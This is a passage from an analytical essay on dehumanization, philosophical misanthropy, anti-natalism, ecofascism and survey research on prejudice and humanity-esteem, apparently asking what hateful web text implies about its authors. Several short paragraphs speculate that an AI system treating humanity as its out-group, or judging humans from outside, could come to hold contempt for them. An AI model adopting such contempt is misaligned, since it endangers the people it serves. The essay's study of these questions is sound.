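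Treating dehumanization as a matter of degree answers the point about traitors well, but it doesn't answer Over's complaint about which traits count as human. Spite, jealousy and disloyalty are as human as refinement, but Haslam's account gives them little place. Over predicts that if researchers asked what distinguishes humans from angels, instead of from other species, people would mention greed, laziness and spite. By that standard, an out-group that people consider spiteful would seem more human than their own group. She has not tested the prediction, and Kteily and colleagues did include "rude", "stingy" and "irresponsible" among their uniquely human traits. Still, her example shows why it is hard to infer someone's attitude toward humanity from an insult, since the same person may think of reason when comparing humans with rats and of greed when comparing them with angels.

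### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

Manne's and Smith's cases may partly involve different kinds of violence. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham stated their result in the title of a 2017 paper, *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. Instrumental violence harms people as a means to something else, such as money or cheap labour. People commit moral violence because they think the victim deserves it.

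According to Over, the paper found that participants who denied that sweatshop workers could form plans or feel love and pain were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour, but that reflecting on a target's mental states increased violence that people saw as morally justified. That makes sense, because only someone responsible for their actions can deserve punishment. Lynch mobs in the American South claimed to be doing justice, and Nazi propaganda cast Germans as the victims of Jewish plots.

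A passage that denies that workers have feelings, so that readers can profit from them with a clear conscience, suggests that its author expects human feelings to matter. A passage that accuses a people of treason doesn't suggest this, because its author treats them as human and hates them for what they have supposedly done. The audits of web text did not separate these two kinds of hostility, so they don't show how much of it fits the argument from the insult.

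### If Manne is right

If Manne is right about most cases, a man who hates a minority usually hates its members as rivals or traitors. He objects to what they have done or to the place they claim in society. Being human makes them able to betray him, but it also makes his friends able to stand by him, so it cannot be what he hates. His hatred of the group is therefore no evidence that he hates human beings in general.

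The stronger claim fails. Without the assumption that the hater values human status, his text is no longer evidence against contempt for the species. It is close to neutral, just as we learn little about a man's view of mankind from his hatred of his neighbour.

Manne's account suggests how hatred might extend to humanity as a whole. Nearly everyone has the capacities that make a rival dangerous, such as judgement and the power to shame or coerce. People who hate a group exempt their own side, but an agent with no side among humans, such as an AI system that counted all of humanity as its out-group, would have no humans to exempt.

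### How people can praise humanity and despise a group

The remaining step, from ranking being human highly to not despising the species, may fail because a person can admire humanity while picturing only his own kind of people. It still seems the safest of the three.

*Social Discrimination and Tolerance in Intergroup Relations* (Mummendey and Wenzel, 1999) proposes a theory of how this happens. People compare two groups by reference to a larger category that includes both. Germans and Poles, for instance, can compare themselves as Europeans. The group closer to the larger category's prototype looks better. But each group tends to picture the prototype in its own image, which psychologists call in-group projection. Germans who picture the typical European as rather like a German will see Poles as falling short as Europeans simply because they differ from Germans.

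The theory, applied to humanity, explains how praise for the species can increase contempt for a group. A nationalist might sincerely admire human reason, courage and family feeling, and take his own nation, perhaps 1% of the people alive, as the standard for all three. Foreigners who live differently will then seem to him defective as human beings, and the more he values humanity, the worse this supposed defect will seem.

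The American ratings on the Ascent scale fit this picture, with Americans near the human end and Muslims well below. Other findings fit it less well. In an Australian study that Kteily and colleagues cite, Anglo-Australians denied ethnic Chinese people human nature traits but rated them higher than their own group on uniquely human traits.

In-group projection undercuts the third premise. Someone can value being human very highly and still have contempt for most people, because he esteems an ideal of humanity and extends that esteem only to those he thinks match it.

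Placing a high value on being human can also help the people an insult targets. In *Humanism*, the philosopher Karen Ng (2021) draws on Marx and Frantz Fanon to argue that particular injustices can appear as dehumanization only against the background of a human form of life that everyone shares. On her view, protests against slavery and demands for universal emancipation rely on that shared standard. Web text contains such protests as well as insults. Unlike people who write the insults, the protesters require only membership of the species to count someone as fully human. Mendu and colleagues found far more pages that discuss hatred and violence than pages that promote them, and some of the pages that discuss them presumably side with the victims.

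### A status that people can withdraw

Readers of dehumanizing text learn which groups the writer despises. They also learn that looks and birth do not settle whether someone counts as human, that a person in authority can declare a whole people to be something else, and what that declaration permits. In Rwanda in 1993, a radio broadcaster told listeners that they had to kill the Tutsis because they were cockroaches. A statement of that form could be made about any group, as could the sentence about pests in *HateCheck*.

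People quickly learn to dehumanize others. In Kteily and Hodson's studies, participants who believed that others saw them as less than human dehumanized those others in return, so being a target did not make them wary of the idea. Smith's account of experts suggests that dehumanization spreads easily because once people trust an authority over what they see when judging who is human, that authority can choose the next target.

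A language model trained to predict dehumanizing text would probably learn the sentence pattern that denies a group's humanity, as well as the groups usually named in it. It would also learn that the speaker normally belongs to a "we" that remains human and deserves protection. Experiments would be needed to find out which of these lessons would shape a model's behaviour, but in the text itself people are protected only by their status as human, and that status can be lost.

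It is hard to deny human status to everyone at once, because the insult depends on a comparison with other people. A writer who calls the whole human race vermin has no human in-group left as the standard, so he has to judge humanity by something else, such as the suffering of animals, the state of the planet or a moral ideal that nobody meets.

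## Misanthropy as a judgement on humanity

Satirists and philosophers have judged humanity by all of these standards and concluded that it falls short. This attitude is called misanthropy, a negative judgement of humanity in general or a negative feeling toward it. The word comes from the Greek for "hatred" and "human being", and in ordinary speech a misanthrope is still someone who hates and avoids people. Ian James Kidd rejects that meaning as too narrow in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy* (2021). He defines misanthropy as "systematic condemnation of the moral character of humankind as it has come to be", which leaves open whether people had to turn out this way.

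Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, accepts that racists and misogynists bear a general ill will toward large groups, but he doesn't count them as misanthropes, because a misanthrope's ill will is toward human beings in general. He imagines a man who dislikes people because he finds them too proud. If the man learns that one acquaintance isn't proud, he will stop disliking that acquaintance but remain a misanthrope, since he still believes that the rest have the fault. A racist can likewise make an exception for a colleague and still despise the colleague's people. Since both attitudes allow exceptions, the difference between them is how many people they cover.

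### Feeling and judgement

Svoboda distinguishes four attitudes that people call misanthropy. Dislike is a distaste for other people. Hatred, as he uses the word, includes wishing them ill. Contempt is the belief that other people have little value compared with oneself. The fourth, which he defends and calls cognitivist misanthropy, is the judgement that humanity is morally bad. Someone who makes this judgement can include himself in it and still like people and wish them well.

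A judgement can be true or false, so evidence can count for or against it. Svoboda doubts that we can assess a feeling such as dislike in that way. A feeling also doesn't determine how someone will behave. Kant's cold-hearted benefactor has no warmth for people but reliably treats them as morality requires. Even someone who hates humanity in Svoboda's sense could meet all his obligations to others, although his ill will would make him inclined not to. The philosopher Lisa Gerber, who defines misanthropy as mistrust, hatred and disgust, calls it a vice that leads to despair. Svoboda thinks this may well be true of people who hate humanity, but he sees no reason why the judgement alone should have that effect.

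People who share the judgement can live with it very differently. *Philosophical Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2020) describes four stances, two of which Kant had named. The Enemy of Mankind, full of hatred and disgust, wants to hurt people or tear civilisation down. The Fugitive from Mankind fears what people are and what he would become by living among them, so he withdraws to an island or a monastery. Kant rejected both. He thought hatred destroys the respect we owe to others even when they fail, and that nobody can become good without a human community.

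Kidd adds two stances, the Activist and the Quietist. Confucius, his example of an Activist, condemned the state of his world and tried to reform it by teaching disciples and advising any ruler who would listen. The Daoist Zhuangzi, a Quietist, thought most people confused and restless, avoided political office and kept company with a few trusted friends. Of the four, only the Enemy sets out to harm anyone. But Kidd finds that many misanthropes swing between stances. Confucius sometimes talked of sailing away, then calmed down and returned to his work, and in old age he became more resigned. Knowing that someone has a low opinion of humanity is therefore little help in predicting what he will do to people.

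### The evidence against humanity

Some people do terrible things, but a misanthrope has to show more than that. According to Kidd, he must show that human failings are entrenched in our institutions and ways of life, obvious to anyone who looks, and present almost everywhere. A defender of humanity can reply that the worst behaviour occurs in extreme situations, such as war, or comes from extreme people, such as psychopaths. Misanthropes answer by pointing to the small cruelties, steady lying and indifference to the suffering of strangers in everyday life.

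David Cooper's *Animals and Misanthropy* (2018) draws its evidence from how people treat animals. Cooper argues that the treatment of hundreds of billions of animals shows callousness, greed, arrogance and wilful ignorance on a vast scale, and that animals themselves mostly lack these vices. Svoboda largely agrees but thinks the evidence should be broader. He reasons that if people were monstrous to animals but admirable to one another, they could escape the verdict by leaving animals alone. He also thinks Cooper blames institutions too much and the people who run them too little.

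Svoboda opens his own case with a thought experiment. A probe finds a distant planet where one intelligent species is driving others to extinction and endangering itself. The species understands what it is doing and could afford to stop, but its powerful members prefer short-term gains. Svoboda expects us to condemn that species and sees no reason to judge our own differently. His main argument runs as follows:

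1. Humans have committed many atrocities and still commit them.
2. A great many humans took part in these atrocities or made them possible.
3. Many humans are not serious about being moral.
4. Many humans have good features, but their bad features matter more.
5. So humans in general are morally bad.

Svoboda offers this as strong evidence for the conclusion, not as proof. For the third premise he relies mostly on public hypocrisy, such as condemning an enemy's invasion while excusing one's own. He also asks his students to say anonymously what they would do with a ring that made them invisible. Virtually all admit they would steal or deceive, and nobody has ever refused the ring on principle, though nobody has mentioned murder either. He concedes that this is weak evidence.

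The argument depends most on its fourth premise, because without it a critic could argue that rescues, charities and ordinary kindness offset the massacres. The premise expresses what Svoboda calls the Asymmetry Thesis: other things being equal, a morally bad feature counts for significantly more than a good one. His example is someone who has murdered one person and saved five. Even if all six lives had equal value, we would think of her first as a murderer. Similarly, a slash across 5% of a painting reduces its value by much more than 5%.

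Another possible explanation of the murderer example is that we condemn her because saving lives gives nobody a right to kill. That rule is about what one person may do, so we can't use it to weigh the good and bad in a whole species, where the rescuers and the murderers are mostly different people. We wouldn't call a town of 100,000 people bad because ten of them are murderers. Svoboda would answer that the guilt is much wider, since millions of people obeyed, profited or looked away. The verdict on humanity then depends on how guilty people are when they look away, which is much harder to settle than whether genocide is wrong.

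A racist could also use the Asymmetry Thesis, listing the crimes of a minority and dismissing everything else its members have done. Svoboda would reply that he applies the rule selectively, because the racist's own people would fail the same test.

Some critics would blame capitalism, imperialism or another system instead of humanity. Svoboda replies that people create and sustain these systems, and that atrocities have occurred under many different ones. *From Vices to Corruption to Misanthropy* (Kidd, 2023) connects the two kinds of blame, arguing that we grasp the significance of human vices only when we see how institutions encourage them. Other critics doubt that anyone is truly responsible for their character or actions. Svoboda thinks that if they are right, human character and actions could still be bad, though not blameworthy, since a genocide would be just as horrific if its planners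 had no control over what they did.

### The argument against having children

Anti-natalism is the view that it is wrong to have children. The South African philosopher David Benatar, its best-known defender, published "The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-Natalism" in 2015. He argues that we have a presumptive duty not to create new members of any species that causes vast amounts of pain, suffering and death, and that humans are such a species. He thinks that if another species did as much damage, we would quickly recommend that nobody breed it.

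The word "presumptive" means that other considerations can outweigh the duty. A couple might argue that their child would do more good than harm, but this is hard to argue for an average child, because most people eat animals throughout their lives. A stronger objection is that the argument may justify less than Benatar concludes, because if eating animals does most of the harm, parents could meet much of the duty by raising vegetarians.

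Benatar is better known for arguing that coming into existence always harms the person, an argument that has nothing to do with human wickedness. The absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, he says, but the absence of pleasure is bad only if it deprives somebody. He calls this kind of argument philanthropic, because it opposes birth for the sake of the people who would be born. So a page that urges people to stop having children may express sympathy for human beings, condemnation of them or both. Svoboda, also an anti-natalist, combines the two by pointing out that a new person is likely both to do wrong and to suffer it.

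### Misanthropic thoughts without a misanthrope

Norlock (2021) worries in *Misanthropy and Misanthropes* that if a negative verdict on humanity were enough to make someone a misanthrope, the word would cover almost any adult who watches the news and exclaims that people are awful. She accepts the verdict herself, but reserves "misanthrope" for someone who thinks it appropriate and weighty and lets it govern the rest of their outlook or character. She takes the idea from Kate Manne, who uses "misogyny" broadly but "misogynist" sparingly, as a warning label for people whose attitudes are more extreme and more consistent than most.

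Norlock gives the example of the philosopher Claudia Card, who wrote two books on atrocities and thought that humans cause them everywhere. In 2012 Norlock tried to persuade her to make this belief more central to her view of the world. Card declined, saying that she believed in people's capacity to be ethical and caring and to change greatly. They agreed about the evidence but gave it different importance in their lives. The philosopher Raja Halwani describes a "soft" misanthrope, who responds to humanity's failure with compassion and pity.

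Most writers who complain that people are awful are probably exasperated for the moment, and the complaint doesn't affect the rest of their lives. A search of web text for hostility to humanity that counted every such complaint would greatly overstate the number of misanthropic authors.

### Hard cases

In September 1725 Jonathan Swift, who was about to publish *Gulliver's Travels*, wrote to the poet Alexander Pope that he hated all nations, professions and communities and gave all his love to individuals. Above all he hated "that animal called man", although he loved John, Peter and Thomas. He added that the whole book rested on this misanthropy. On Kidd's account, a misanthrope condemns something collective and can still love individual people. Two months later Swift told Pope that he didn't hate mankind after all. He said the people who hated it were those who expected human beings to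 be reasonable and were angry when they were disappointed. Although Swift used the word "hate", he was judging the species and did not wish to harm its members.

Dostoevsky describes the reverse of Swift's attitude in *The Brothers Karamazov*. A doctor dreams of serving mankind and might go to the cross for it, but he can't share a room with anyone for two days. He comes to hate one man for eating slowly and another for blowing his nose. The more he detests people individually, he says, the more he loves humanity. If he held power over people, their safety would depend on whether he acted on his principles, like Kant's benefactor, or on his irritation. Swift's friends would be safer with Swift than with the doctor, but strangers might do better with the doctor, who at least intends to serve them.

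Some misanthropes exempt themselves or an elite from their condemnation. Their attitude is contempt, which Svoboda says seems unavoidably elitist because it requires looking down on others. It is closer to hatred of a group than to the judgement he defends, because these misanthropes keep a set of admirable humans as their standard, although they choose them by talent or virtue instead of birth. Norlock describes a version of misanthropy that can look like optimism. Some people measure humanity against an ideal of the perfect body and conclude that the world would be better without disability. They expect a splendid future for the species and would pursue it whether or not people consented. She calls this outlook misanthropic because these people find humanity unsatisfactory as it is. In practice it threatens disabled people first, so it is also hostility toward a group.

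Writers use "ecofascism" in two senses. In the 1980s the philosopher Tom Regan condemned a theory of J. Baird Callicott's as "environmental fascism". Callicott had argued that only the whole community of living things has value in itself, so people should cull deer when the community needs it. Applied consistently, the rule would also allow people to sacrifice humans. Svoboda sees nothing misanthropic in this, because the theory treats individuals of every species alike. He is right that it expresses no hatred of humans, but it would still permit serious harm to them.

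Ecofascism is a far-right outlook that combines environmental alarm with racism. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an eco-fascist. He claimed that killing immigrants would reduce overpopulation and so protect the environment. His attitude was group-directed hostility, because he used a complaint about humanity to justify killing some people and leaving the world to others, including his own people. Texts like his can be recognised by the writer's complaint that there are too many humans, combined with the claim that the surplus is always among other peoples.

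The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which the American teacher Les Knight founded in 1991, asks everyone to stop having children so that the species gradually dies out and the rest of nature can recover. Its supporters single out no group and wish nobody harm. They say they care about life on Earth and deny being misanthropes who enjoy disasters. They judge humanity's effect on the planet to be negative, but their attitude is concern for other living things, without hatred.

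Svoboda reaches a similar position by argument. He thinks the world would be better without humans, but he rejects the hope that people will die off. He says one can look forward to a world free of human wrongdoing without celebrating any process that leads to it. A critic might say that whoever wills an end must will some means to it. Svoboda replies that hoping is not willing, because someone who hopes for a good outcome need not try to bring it about. That answer is adequate for a philosopher, who can't end the species. Someone who could end it would have to decide whether to act, and then only the moral rules against killing would rule it out. Svoboda accepts those rules, and they protect people better than his distinction between hoping and willing does.

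Svoboda's claim that the world would be better without humans also depends on a calculation. If an animal's life has a thousandth of the value of a human life, about eight trillion animals would equal the eight billion people now alive, and he thinks there are enough other creatures to outweigh us. But the calculation supports him only if most of those animals have lives worth living, and many wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators. Svoboda regards this suffering as bad but not morally bad, because no moral agent causes it. Someone who cared mainly about suffering might not think a world of wild animals was an improvement.

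### What readers could learn from misanthropic writing

Most of these writers condemn human beings for what they do to victims. Svoboda cites the Holocaust, the killing of Native Americans, the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the imprisonment of refugee children, and factory farming. He also quotes Arthur Schopenhauer, the nineteenth-century philosopher best known as a misanthrope, responding to a report about slavery in the United States. Schopenhauer calls the slaveholders "devils in human form". He is outraged on behalf of the people they enslaved, and someone who didn't care about human beings would have no reason to be. Propagandists who call a people vermin, by contrast, condemn the victims.

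Svoboda relies throughout on what he calls common-sense morality, which includes the rule that killing innocent people is wrong. His condemnation of humanity depends on this rule, which also forbids exterminating humanity. A careful reader would therefore learn his moral standard along with his judgement, and a reader who accepted the judgement for his reasons would have grounds to protect people from one another.

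Readers could learn less reassuring lessons from other misanthropic texts. In some environmental writing, the victims are all forests and animals, and humans appear only as the culprits. A reader could learn from it to care about other living things but not about people. A post that says only that humans are a virus and that the planet would be better off without them condemns humanity without giving the moral standard behind the judgement. Such posts are probably far more common on the web than books of philosophy, and many of them are jokes or expressions of despair. A language model trained to predict all this text could learn the sympathy for victims, the slogan, or both, depending on what each text contained and how often it occurred.

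Svoboda considers the objection that misanthropy is dangerous. He replies that danger wouldn't make the view false and that we would still have moral reasons to treat people well. He adds that people already value human life so little that the view could hardly make things worse, and that they would almost never adopt it because nobody likes to hear that their own species is bad. The last reply depends on a human audience. An AI system would have no species pride to protect, and a model trained on his book could learn from it without finding it agreeable.

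The judgement might also change if an AI system adopted it. Svoboda writes "we" and doesn't claim to be better than anyone else, which is how he distinguishes his judgement from contempt. A system that didn't count itself as human would have to replace "we" with "they". If it also thought itself better than the humans it was judging, its attitude would be contempt by Svoboda's own definition, even though it had learned every premise from someone who included himself in the criticism.

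## Whether hatred of many groups adds up to hatred of humanity

Different writers' hatreds of particular groups do not add up to hatred of humanity. Misanthropes condemn the whole species, whereas people who write hateful web pages usually condemn one part of it. Together, these writers have probably insulted every nation, religion and sex, so someone who read enough of their pages might wrongly conclude that the web expresses hatred of humanity.

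Even if every group has an author who hates it, there may be no author who hates every group. Similarly, every child in a school has a mother, but no woman is the mother of them all. Logicians call this mistake a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "every" and "some". If H(a, g) means that author a hates group g, then ∀g ∃a H(a, g) means that each group has an author who hates it, possibly a different one each time, while ∃a ∀g H(a, g) means that a single author hates them all.

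Even that author might not hate humanity. Someone may dislike all nations, churches and parties out of affection for people, because these groups set people against one another. A low opinion of humanity also doesn't require hatred of any particular group. Svoboda, for example, judges human beings to be morally bad without singling out any group.

### An example with four authors

A hypothetical world has four equally large groups, A, B, C and D, with one author from each. Each author rates every group from −10 (hatred) to +10 (love), and loves their own group, hates one other and mildly likes the remaining two.

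| Author's group | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Rating of D | Author's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +8 | −8 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| B | +2 | +8 | −8 | +2 | +1 |
| C | +2 | +2 | +8 | −8 | +1 |
| D | −8 | +2 | +2 | +8 | +1 |
| Group's average | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Each of the four groups is hated by at least one author, but every author has a slightly favourable view of the four groups taken together, so no author is a misanthrope.

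Their writing may look much worse than their attitudes. Suppose that anger makes people write, so that each author produces 60 sentences about the group he hates, 20 about his own and ten about each of the others. Suppose also that each sentence is as warm or as hostile as the author's rating. Of the 400 sentences, 240 are then hostile, and the average sentence scores

0.6 × (−8) + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = −2.8

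although every author's average rating is +1. The corpus counts an attitude each time somebody writes it down, so the attitudes that people express most often dominate it.

Suppose four misanthropes wrote the corpus instead of these partisans. Each rates every group, including their own, at −8, and writes 15 hostile sentences about each group and 40 about gardening. This corpus also has 240 hostile sentences, 60 about each group. An auditor who only counted hostile sentences by target would get the same counts for both corpora, so the counts would not be evidence that misanthropes wrote either one.

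The auditor could tell the corpora apart by counting friendly sentences too, since the partisans wrote 160 and the misanthropes none. Sorting the sentences by author would also work, because it would show whether the same people attack every group. Audits of training text have done neither.

The example proves only that the inference can fail. It assumes that each author hates a single group. If most people who hate one group also hate many others, real authors may resemble the misanthropes more than the partisans do.

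### Whom people picture as humanity

The averages in the table also count each group by its size, which few people would do if somebody asked them what they thought of humanity. We can allow for this by giving each group a weight, w, that shows how much it contributes to the person's idea of humanity. If r is the person's rating of a group and the weights add up to 1, then

rating of humanity = w(A) × r(A) + w(B) × r(B) + w(C) × r(C) + w(D) × r(D)

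With equal weights, the author from group A rates humanity at +1. Through in-group projection, he may mostly picture his own people when he thinks of humanity. If he gives them a weight of 0.7 and every other group 0.1, his rating rises to +5.2. If he instead thinks of humanity as everyone else, with a weight of 0.1 for his own group and 0.3 for each of the others, it falls to −0.4. He feels the same about the four groups in all three cases.

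There is evidence that web text gives unequal weights to women and men, two groups of nearly equal size. *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men* (Bailey, Williams and Cimpian, 2022) used word vectors from the May 2017 Common Crawl archive, which held more than 630 billion words. It compared 30 words for people in general, including "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 words for men. On average, the words for people were closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The difference in cosine was only about 0.017, but this was a medium-sized effect relative to the spread of the values (*d* = 0.465).

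Bailey and colleagues got the same result, with smaller effects, for 538 words for people's traits and 252 verbs for what people do or undergo. Words for women were closer to traits that raters considered typical of women, such as sympathetic, than to traits typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both. One would expect this pattern if writers treated men as people in general and women as a special case.

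A cosine does not measure approval or disapproval, so this finding concerns the weights, not the ratings. It still affects the inference from groups to humanity, because a writer who pictures humanity as mostly male can despise women without thinking less of humanity. His praise of "mankind" may not extend to women either.

### People who hate one group often hate others

The assumption that each author hates only one group is unrealistic. People who are prejudiced against one group tend to be prejudiced against others too, which psychologists call generalized prejudice. *Generalized Prejudice* (2016), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, describes a 1946 test by Hartley, who asked participants how much social distance they wanted from 39 groups, most of them ethnic, and from three he had made up, including the "Pireneans". Many of the ratings were substantially correlated, including those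 of the made-up groups.

Gordon Allport, whose 1954 book shaped the field, called it "one of the facts of which we are most certain" that people who reject one group tend to reject others. According to the handbook chapter, a single underlying factor accounts for more than half of the differences between people in how much they devalue immigrants, women, gay people, and old, overweight or disabled people. The link may be getting stronger. Dolan (2025), in *Political conservatism increasingly linked to generalized prejudice in the United States*, reports a study in which prejudices against different marginalized groups became more closely tied to one another and to politics over two decades.

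If the author from group A rated all three other groups at −8, his equally weighted average would drop from +1 to −4. Generalized prejudice therefore makes hostile text better evidence of hostility to most people than the example suggested. But his hatred still excludes his own group, and if he mostly pictured his own people when he thought of humanity, giving them a weight of 0.7, he would rate humanity at +3.2.

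Whether haters always spare their own group depends on what generalized prejudice is. It could be a dislike of anyone who isn't one of "us", or a tendency to look down on whoever ranks low. Researchers had mostly asked about groups with little power or status, so their results fit both explanations. Psychologists tested the two explanations in seven studies, including experiments and national probability samples of 9,907 and 4,037 people. Personality traits did not predict bias in favour of one's own group when groups did not differ in power or status. The traits also predicted prejudice toward low-status groups much better than prejudice toward high-status ones.

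Women and overweight people who scored high on generalized prejudice devalued their own groups. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology gives the example of racist women, who are typically also sexist, but against other women rather than men. In their review *Generalized Prejudice*, Bergh and Brandt (2022) therefore challenge the idea that such prejudice pits "us" against "them".

So some people are hostile even to groups they belong to, which the example ruled out. But someone who despises immigrants and disabled people because they rank low presumably respects those who rank high. This attitude is unpleasant and may affect most people, but it is a preference about how people should be ranked and doesn't condemn them for being human.

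Bergh and Brandt (2021), in *Mapping Principal Dimensions of Prejudice in the United States*, chose a broad range of groups without relying on a particular theory. They found that expressed prejudice varied along three dimensions: prejudice toward marginalized groups such as immigrants and racial minorities, toward unconventional groups such as atheists, and toward privileged groups such as rich people and politicians. If all prejudice came from a dislike of human beings, one dimension would have been enough to describe it.

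However, there was some evidence of a general tendency to be negative about all the groups, which *Prejudice Across Species Lines* (Jaeger, 2024) calls "misanthropy". People who score high on it come closest to the author who hates every group. But some people give low marks to whatever they rate, so the tendency may partly reflect how they use a rating scale. Researchers could test this by asking the same people to rate films, foods and towns. If those who gave low marks to all the groups also gave low marks to these, the name "misanthropy" would be misleading.

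### Prejudice and the place of humans above nature

If hatred of groups came from contempt for human beings, prejudiced people should rank humans lower than unprejudiced people do. Jaeger's data suggest the opposite, although he used them to study whether people who devalue human groups also devalue animals.

His larger study used the European Values Survey of 2008, with 56,759 participants in 46 countries. From a list of 15 groups, they picked those they would not like as neighbours. They also rated how strongly they agreed that "humans were meant to rule over nature". Those who rejected neighbours of another race were more likely to agree, with an odds ratio of 1.28. If half of the other participants agreed, about 56% of those who rejected such neighbours would have agreed. After controls for sex, age, education, income, religion and politics, the ratio was 1.22.

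Participants who rejected a larger number of marginalized groups were also more likely to agree, but rejecting groups that are not usually marginalized, such as Christians, large families and heavy drinkers, made no significant difference. This fits the view that generalized prejudice is about rank. Jaeger reviews earlier research by Dhont and colleagues, which found that prejudice against ethnic minorities and disregard for animals were no longer significantly related after the researchers controlled for social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchies between groups. Someone with that preference may rank some people below others and all animals below people.

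In a second study, of 1,566 Dutch people, those with more negative views of immigrants viewed eating meat from conventional farms more favourably and felt less discomfort about it. The correlations were rarely larger than 0.2.

The European result supports part of the argument from the vermin insult, which was that people who degrade others by denying them human status tend to value that status. But the association is small and rests on a single statement, that humans should rule over nature. People can agree with that without thinking well of humans. Religious participants agreed more often, and some of them may have thought that God gave a sinful species authority over the animals. The survey is therefore weak evidence that prejudiced people esteem humanity, though it provides no evidence that they look down on it.

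### A low opinion of "most people"

The most direct test of whether prejudice goes with misanthropy is Sullivan and Adelson's *Ethnocentrism and misanthropy* (1954). They took 29 statements from existing scales of ethnic prejudice, replaced the names of the minorities with "people", "most people" or "humans", and called the result the M scale, for misanthropy. Scores on the M scale had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on a 20-item scale of general ethnic intolerance.

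Questionnaires contain random error, which weakens the observed correlation. Psychologists correct for this by dividing by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of scale 1 × reliability of scale 2)

The corrected figure was 0.53. The two scales share between 18% and 28% of their variance, which are the squares of the two correlations. If scores on both scales are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.43 means that 64% of the more intolerant half of the population are also in the more misanthropic half. The other 36% are more intolerant than most people but less misanthropic than most.

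This would make the claim that hostility toward groups is evidence of hostility toward humans partly true of people. But the method probably inflated the correlation. The M scale kept the wording of prejudice scales, so a person who tended to agree with harsh statements would score high on it whatever he thought of people. In the 1950s, the psychologist Bass proposed this habit of agreement, called acquiescence, as an alternative explanation for the results of such questionnaires.

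*The Authoritarian Personality I* summarises a more interesting explanation from Sullivan and Adelson. They thought that as a potential misanthrope becomes more frustrated and withdrawn, his in-group shrinks until it contains only himself, and everyone else becomes the out-group. His prejudices against particular groups are then part of a hostility toward everyone else. The theory describes how group hatred could become hatred of humanity, but a correlation between two questionnaires can't show that anyone's in-group shrank in this way.

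Many later researchers have measured misanthropy as distrust. UBC Sauder's *Faith in People* describes the five-item scale that Morris Rosenberg published in 1956, with statements such as "If you don't watch yourself, people will take advantage of you." The General Social Survey, a large recurring survey of American adults, adapted three of the items to ask whether most people can be trusted, would try to be fair and try to be helpful. Tom W. Smith's *Factors Relating to Misanthropy in Contemporary American Society* (1996) combines the answers into a score from 3, the most favourable, to 9, the least. In the surveys from 1972 to 1994, 26.5% of respondents scored 3 and 22.3% scored 9.

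It would be wrong to call that 22.3% haters of humanity, because a person can distrust strangers and still wish them well. The scale correlated at only about 0.27 with the belief that human nature is "fundamentally perverse and corrupt", so it measures something different from a moral judgement on the species. The answers also depend on the wording and order of the questions. In a 1983 experiment, 57% of respondents said that most people can be trusted, but only 36.5% did when the interviewer offered the alternative that "you can't be too careful". In 1989, 47.8% said that most people can be trusted when the question followed others about work and life, compared with 34.2% when it followed questions about crime.

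The difference between Black and white Americans shows most clearly that the scale can mistake distrust of one group for distrust of people in general. Black respondents averaged 7.23 and white respondents 5.65. Tom W. Smith points out that most people in America are white, so questions about "most people" in effect ask Black respondents about white people. In 1982, only 7.3% of Black respondents said they could trust most white people. Black respondents who had more contact with white people scored lower on misanthropy, while contact between the races made no difference to other respondents' scores.

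A prejudice researcher who relied on these scores would conclude that the people whom others had treated worst held some of the lowest opinions of humanity. Those people had learned to be careful with a particular majority, but their answers were scored as opinions of human beings in general.

### Identification with all humanity

Distrust of people is compatible with caring about them. McFarland, Webb and Brown (2012), in *All Humanity Is My Ingroup*, measured that care directly with their Identification With All Humanity scale. They took the idea from the psychologists Alfred Adler and Abraham Maslow, who thought fully mature individuals care deeply about all of humanity, not only their own groups. The 2012 studies found that this identification is more than the absence of ethnocentrism, the tendency to put one's own group at the centre and judge others by it. *Identification With All Humanity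 as a Moral Concept and Psychological Construct*, a later review, concludes that it is also more than the absence of prejudice and its sources. The review cites studies of people who rescued Jews during the Holocaust, whose most widely shared quality was a sense of belonging to one human family.

If care for humanity is more than the absence of prejudice, an unprejudiced person may still care little about people in distant countries. A low score on the scale therefore means that someone cares little about humanity as a whole, whether out of indifference or hostility. The finding also matters for training text, because removing hateful pages would not by itself add pages that express care.

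*All Humanity Is My Ingroup* treats this care as one trait, but *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity* reports two factors in three separate samples. One consists of items about helping, responsibility and loyalty, which come close to what Adler and Maslow had in mind. The other consists of items psychologists use to measure how strongly people identify with a group. So a person may feel a duty to help people everywhere without thinking of himself mainly as a member of humanity, or the reverse. An agent that wasn't human could have one with none of the other.

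### Humanity-esteem

A third measure, humanity-esteem, comes closest to the stance discussed here because it covers unfavourable as well as favourable views of humanity. *Oh the humanity! Humanity-esteem and its social importance* (Luke and Maio, 2009) defines it by analogy with self-esteem. *Do you love humanity?* (Jarrett, 2009) quotes one of the ten items on Luke and Maio's scale, "On the whole, I am satisfied with the evolution of humanity", and a single question answered on a nine-point scale: "Overall, how favourable are you toward human beings in general?"

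Luke and Maio tested the scale on hundreds of students and found that humanity-esteem was related to, but not fully explained by, people's feelings and beliefs about others, such as whether they thought people trustworthy. A nationalist and a pacifist might both express dissatisfaction on the item about evolution, the nationalist because he thinks foreigners have too much influence and the pacifist because people still fight wars.

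In one experiment, researchers showed participants pictures intended to change their humanity-esteem. Some saw positive pictures, such as a child kissing an older relative, with a slogan that celebrated families. Others saw negative ones, such as a Palestinian man carrying a dying boy, with a slogan that blamed unrest for the deaths of innocent people. The positive pictures raised humanity-esteem, and participants who saw them then differentiated less between groups. The negative pictures lowered humanity-esteem, and participants who saw them differentiated more.

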